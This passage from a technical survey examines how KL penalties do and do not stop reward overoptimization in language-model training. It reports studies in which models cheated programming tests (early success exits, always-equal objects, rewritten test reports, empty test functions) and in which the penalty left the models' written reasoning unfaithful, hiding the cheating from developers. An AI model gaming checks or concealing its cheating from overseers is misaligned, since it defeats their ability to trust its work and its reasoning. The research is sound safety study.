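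The researchers compared this method, SignCert-PO, with three others. UWO trains several reward models and lowers the reward where they disagree, BSPO changes how the reward model learns, and AdvPO uses the reward model's training data to estimate how uncertain each score is. The figures are win rates against the reference responses:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
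|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| GRPO variant | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| UWO | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

No method was best in every setting. SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model was small or had learned from few comparisons. Baseline results also vary a lot between studies. On summaries with Pythia 1B, ordinary training reached 21.0% in this study and 62.2% in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with the same gold model, so part of a method's apparent gain can depend on how well the researchers tuned the baseline.

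SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty. At β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At β = 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than ordinary training with the same penalty.

Baldo and colleagues repair the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It describes each habit as a rule, and a smaller model then checks every rollout against the current rules and subtracts 0.5 points for each one it breaks. On the counselling benchmark, the score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37 when training used the reward model alone. With the penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would still have produced a lower score. The method can respond only to habits that already appear in the rollouts, and it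 misses any that the language model does not recognize as a problem.

The researchers also tried to fix the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new comparisons from the habits they had found, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model. Its test-set accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the old one. When they trained a policy on it without the penalties, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the habits the policy exploited were new.

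## Exploits that a KL constraint does not stop

A KL penalty stops an exploit only if the exploit adds enough divergence from the reference model to cancel the extra reward. Some exploits add very little divergence. Others earn exactly the same reward as good answers, so the penalty either suppresses the good answers along with the exploits or suppresses neither.

### Rare responses with enormous scores

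Suppose the reference model produces an exploit with probability $e^{-50}$, about 2 in 10²². The policy learns to use it in 1% of its responses and leaves the rest unchanged. The divergence from the reference model is

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{e^{-50}} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{1-e^{-50}} \approx 0.454 - 0.010 \approx 0.44 \text{ nats}$$

If the exploit scores 1,000 and ordinary responses score around 0, the average reward rises by 10. At β = 1, the KL penalty subtracts only 0.44. A KL limit of 6 nats, one of the targets Ziegler and colleagues used, would allow the exploit in about 13% of responses.

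Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the reward is *heavy-tailed* under the reference model, a KL limit, however small, does not cap the reward a policy can reach. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ as t grows.

Their proof raises the share of responses that score above t to c/t. Those responses add at least about c to the average reward, whatever t is. The divergence is roughly

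$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(r>t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. The table sets c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where P(r > t) is $t^{-3}$, with a light one, where it is $e^{-t}$:

| Scores above | Share of responses | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
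| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the enormous scores are errors, the true reward hardly changes, because nearly all responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Independence is a strong condition, however. In their counterexample, the errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only among middling answers. The highest proxy scores then go to middling answers with positive errors, and stricter selection keeps choosing those answers over better ones.

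The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the KL limit, but not that training would find them. A response with a probability of 2 in 10²² will almost certainly never turn up in a batch by chance, so the policy would have to reach it through intermediate responses that also score well.

Kwa and colleagues' measurements suggest that this failure is not the usual one today. They used two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score random token sequences and text from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, but one was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it could have missed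 worse exploits. Kwa and colleagues think that errors correlated with bad answers better explain the overoptimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured.

Putting an upper limit on the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but the limit does harm if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

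### Wrong answers that earn full reward

A program that gives 1 to accepted answers and 0 to all others cannot produce enormous scores, but it may still accept some wrong answers, which then earn as much as right ones. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, so two responses with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference model.

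Suppose the reference model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 5% of the time:

| β | Right answer | Accepted wrong answer | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 9.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 56.9% | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% | under 0.1% |

At any β, the policy gives four right answers for every accepted wrong one, so a stronger penalty makes the wrong answer rarer only by making the right one rarer too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out more generally that the penalty bounds how much the policy changes but not in which direction. The penalty therefore keeps hacking rare only if the reference model rarely hacks and the bound is tight.

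Training in practice can do better or worse than this optimum, because one set of weights handles every problem. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this effect in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters multiplied single digits, with 64 problems and 100 possible two-digit answers. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, accuracy was 0.44, and about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong.

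When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training without a KL penalty reduced that 13% to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 0.97. The checker rejected each of these wrong answers on the other 63 problems, and because all the problems shared the same model weights, each rejection also made the answer less likely on the problem where it was accepted. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, there were no rejections to make it less likely. Accuracy averaged only 0.84, and results varied widely between runs. Giving each problem its own copy of the model removed the difference between the two cases.

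Li and colleagues then added a KL penalty to the first case, in which sharing weights had helped. Raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 and returned the share of wrong answers among accepted ones to its starting value of 13%. That error rate alone limited accuracy to about 0.87. The rest of the loss came from rejected answers that the penalty kept the model producing.

The penalty thus helps only if the reference model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers is better than the mix training would otherwise reach. That can happen, since at the two largest learning rates all ten runs made the accepted wrong answers more common, even when each run trained on only one problem. The model was tiny, and the researchers had planted the wrong answers in its earlier training, so we can't infer much about large models from the size of these effects.

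Repairing the checker worked better in some cases, depending on which errors the researchers fixed. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. Removing the wrong answer that all problems shared gave an accuracy of 0.987, while removing scattered wrong answers gave 0.909. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points.

### Replacing KL with another distance

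KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become, so even an enormous increase costs little if the policy uses the response rarely. The *chi-squared divergence* depends on the increase itself:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x \frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)} - 1$$

For the exploit with reference probability $e^{-50}$, used 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.44 and the chi-squared divergence is about 5 × 10¹⁷.

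Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a guarantee for this measure. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation ρ on the reference model's behaviour. If G is the gain in true reward and g the gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations, then

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(g - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the divergence rises to 4, the bound is negative, so it does not guarantee any improvement. Unlike a KL limit alone, this inequality can be used to show that a policy has improved, but it requires an estimate of ρ.

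The divergence in the guarantee compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, while the usual KL penalty compares only the actions they choose in a given situation. The difference matters in long tasks, where small changes add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

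Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties with flawed proxy rewards. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using each penalty's best coefficient. Higher values are better.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
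| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Chat responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

For chat, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, less than the spread between the KL runs (0.27). The last column is empty because, for single responses, comparing actions alone is equivalent to comparing both situations and actions. In the simulations, measuring situations as well as actions helped much more than replacing KL did, so the approach may matter most for agents that act over many steps.

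Limiting total variation distance instead of KL is not an improvement. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under such a limit, the best policy makes an action more likely only if that action is optimal for the proxy reward. Moving 1% of the probability uses up the same amount of the limit whether it goes to a common response or an absurd one, so the policy moves it to whichever response scores highest.

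### Reference models that only imitate people

Cohen and colleagues' main concern is the reference model. A KL penalty discourages behaviour that is rare in the reference model, which would be enough reassurance if that model behaved like people whom the developers trust, but a language model only predicts what people would write. In an unfamiliar situation it cannot rule out much, so it gives some probability to behaviour that no person would show. The policy can then adopt such behaviour and incur only a small KL penalty.

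They proved a version of this for an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. After an unprecedented event, there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward from then on. Its total divergence from the predictor depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the event. This is because one explanation is that people behave normally until the event and maximize the reward afterwards, which no earlier data can contradict. More data helps very little, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

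To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, to play a teacher in a conversation. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by a small classifier. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because it either failed to restrain the policy once the policy found a high-scoring strategy or was so strong that the policy never learned. They therefore capped the KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

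With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few empty turns the reference model also predicted more of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the untrained teacher in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat policies and 84.7% with the 10-nat ones.

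A KL limit of 10 nats lets the trained model always produce a pattern that the reference model produces in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations fall silent even that often. In longer conversations, silence took up at least as large a share of the teacher's turns even though the divergence per token was lower, so they advise developers to watch the total divergence. The experiment does not test the whole theory, because the theorem's reason for a strategy being simple does not apply to silence.

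They propose a pessimistic reference model, which considers several plausible models of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If one of the models is correct, a KL limit relative to this reference is at least as strict as one relative to the people themselves. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build such a reference model.

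### Cheating on programming tests

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes experiments at the UK AI Security Institute that tested the KL penalty on tasks where a program computes the reward. The model trained on competitive programming problems and could cheat the test system in three ways. It could create an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or add a file that rewrote the test report. The prompt described these hacks and asked the model not to use them.

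The researchers used DAPO, which also clips the probability ratio, to train four open models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters at β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four learned to hack at most values of β, though in one run the model later stopped hacking. In a wider set of runs that included β = 0.1, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack faster at lower values of β. The penalty slowed hacking but did not reliably prevent it.

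The researchers chose problems that the models could almost never solve, so cheating was nearly the only way to earn the main reward. The prompt described the hacks, and the reference model received the same prompt, so the KL penalty for using them was probably small.

The researchers then noticed a side effect. In some runs with the penalty, the model's written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem, but its code cheated. UK AISI followed this up in June 2026, calling reasoning "unfaithful" if it did not match the output. In three pairs of Olmo runs with different random seeds, reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. In a single pair of Qwen-2.5-32B runs, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty, and almost all of it was with the penalty.

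This probably happens because the hacks are simple enough to write without reasoning about them first. The reward depends almost entirely on the code, so it gives the model little incentive to mention the hack in its reasoning, while the KL penalty pulls the reasoning back towards the reference model's usual attempts at a solution. When UK AISI applied the KL penalty only to the final output, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by about half. A small penalty for unfaithful reasoning eliminated it, but the researchers worry that models could learn to satisfy the judge that detects it.

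The KL penalty can hide evidence of cheating from developers who read a model's reasoning, while the cheating continues. This finding is preliminary because it rests on a few runs with open models and on three hacks that work on every problem. A hack that requires careful planning might be harder to leave out of the reasoning. More visible hacking was not harmless either, since models that hacked openly in the same experiments also behaved badly about three times as often in unrelated tests.

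Another experiment found that the penalty could stop hacking completely. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems from LeetCode. The grader had a flaw that let the model supply its own test function, and an empty function earned full reward. The table gives results under the system prompt used in training:

| Training | Accuracy | Reward hacking |
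|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.0% | 0% |
| No KL penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| KL penalty, coefficient 0.05 | 40.7% | 0% |
| KL penalty only under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated hacking but kept only 2.7 points of the 7.4-point improvement in accuracy. Under the three other prompts, accuracy also stayed within 3 points of the starting model's. Accuracy without a penalty had a spread of 6.3 points between runs, so the exact loss is much less certain than the effect on hacking.

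The method in the last row kept more of the improvement. Training rewarded the model under a prompt that described it as a programmer, but the penalty applied only to its responses without a system prompt. This let the model change more freely on the task while still discouraging changes to its general behaviour. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this made the model less likely to try the hack during training, so the reward had fewer chances to reinforce it.

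The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two groups' results. Qwen3-4B could already solve more than a third of its problems, so it could earn rewards without the hack, which it never used before training. A penalty can work well if it keeps a model from discovering an exploit. The UK AI Security Institute's models had knowledge of the exploits from the start and could earn little reward without them.

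### Why many developers drop the penalty

*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev et al., 2026) describes a coding model from the software company JetBrains, trained with a KL coefficient of 0. It reports that recent large open systems have converged on omitting the penalty. UK AISI, by contrast, writes that most open frontier recipes, including those from DeepSeek and Kimi, have a KL penalty or a per-token term that amounts to one.

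Part of this disagreement may come from different definitions of a KL penalty. Lambert finds no penalty toward a reference model in Kimi K3, and some recipes penalize only divergence from a recent policy. Practice also changes between model versions. Developers of closed models rarely publish whether or how they use a KL penalty, so their current practice is unknown.

The main argument for dropping the penalty is that when a program checks the answers, there is no learned reward model whose training data the policy needs to stay close to. A correct proof or a working program is still correct even if the reference model would never have written it. Long reasoning may require large changes to the model, and the penalty discourages them. UK AISI cites a 2025 study by Vassoyan and colleagues in which a KL term that made up 1% of the loss was enough to restrict exploration. In UK AISI's own runs,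 the term made up 2% to 3% of the loss at β = 0.02. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

The case for keeping the penalty is stronger with a learned reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as a typical part of training from human feedback. Some developers also keep it when they reward correct answers. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) uses it with both PPO and GRPO to train a model that handles images and text. This training changes only a small set of added weights, so switching them off recovers the reference model without a second copy in memory.

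A KL penalty can also preserve qualities that the reward does not measure, such as readability. Shah and colleagues found that it can also keep asynchronous training stable when rollouts are old. Mellum 2 was trained without a KL penalty. During an early run, the version meant to answer directly began to reason at length in its answers, with an average of 7.3 words such as "wait" and "hmm" in each maths response. The developers added a penalty for such words, which reduced the average to 0.6. Reinforcement learning also raised the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 8.4% to 23.1%. A KL penalty might have limited both changes, but the developers did not test one.

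Many training runs also mix types of reward. Kojic and colleagues justify dropping the penalty on the grounds that a program can check every task, but their system also uses a language model to grade free-form answers. That judge can make the same kinds of errors as a reward model, so their argument does not cover the tasks the judge grades.
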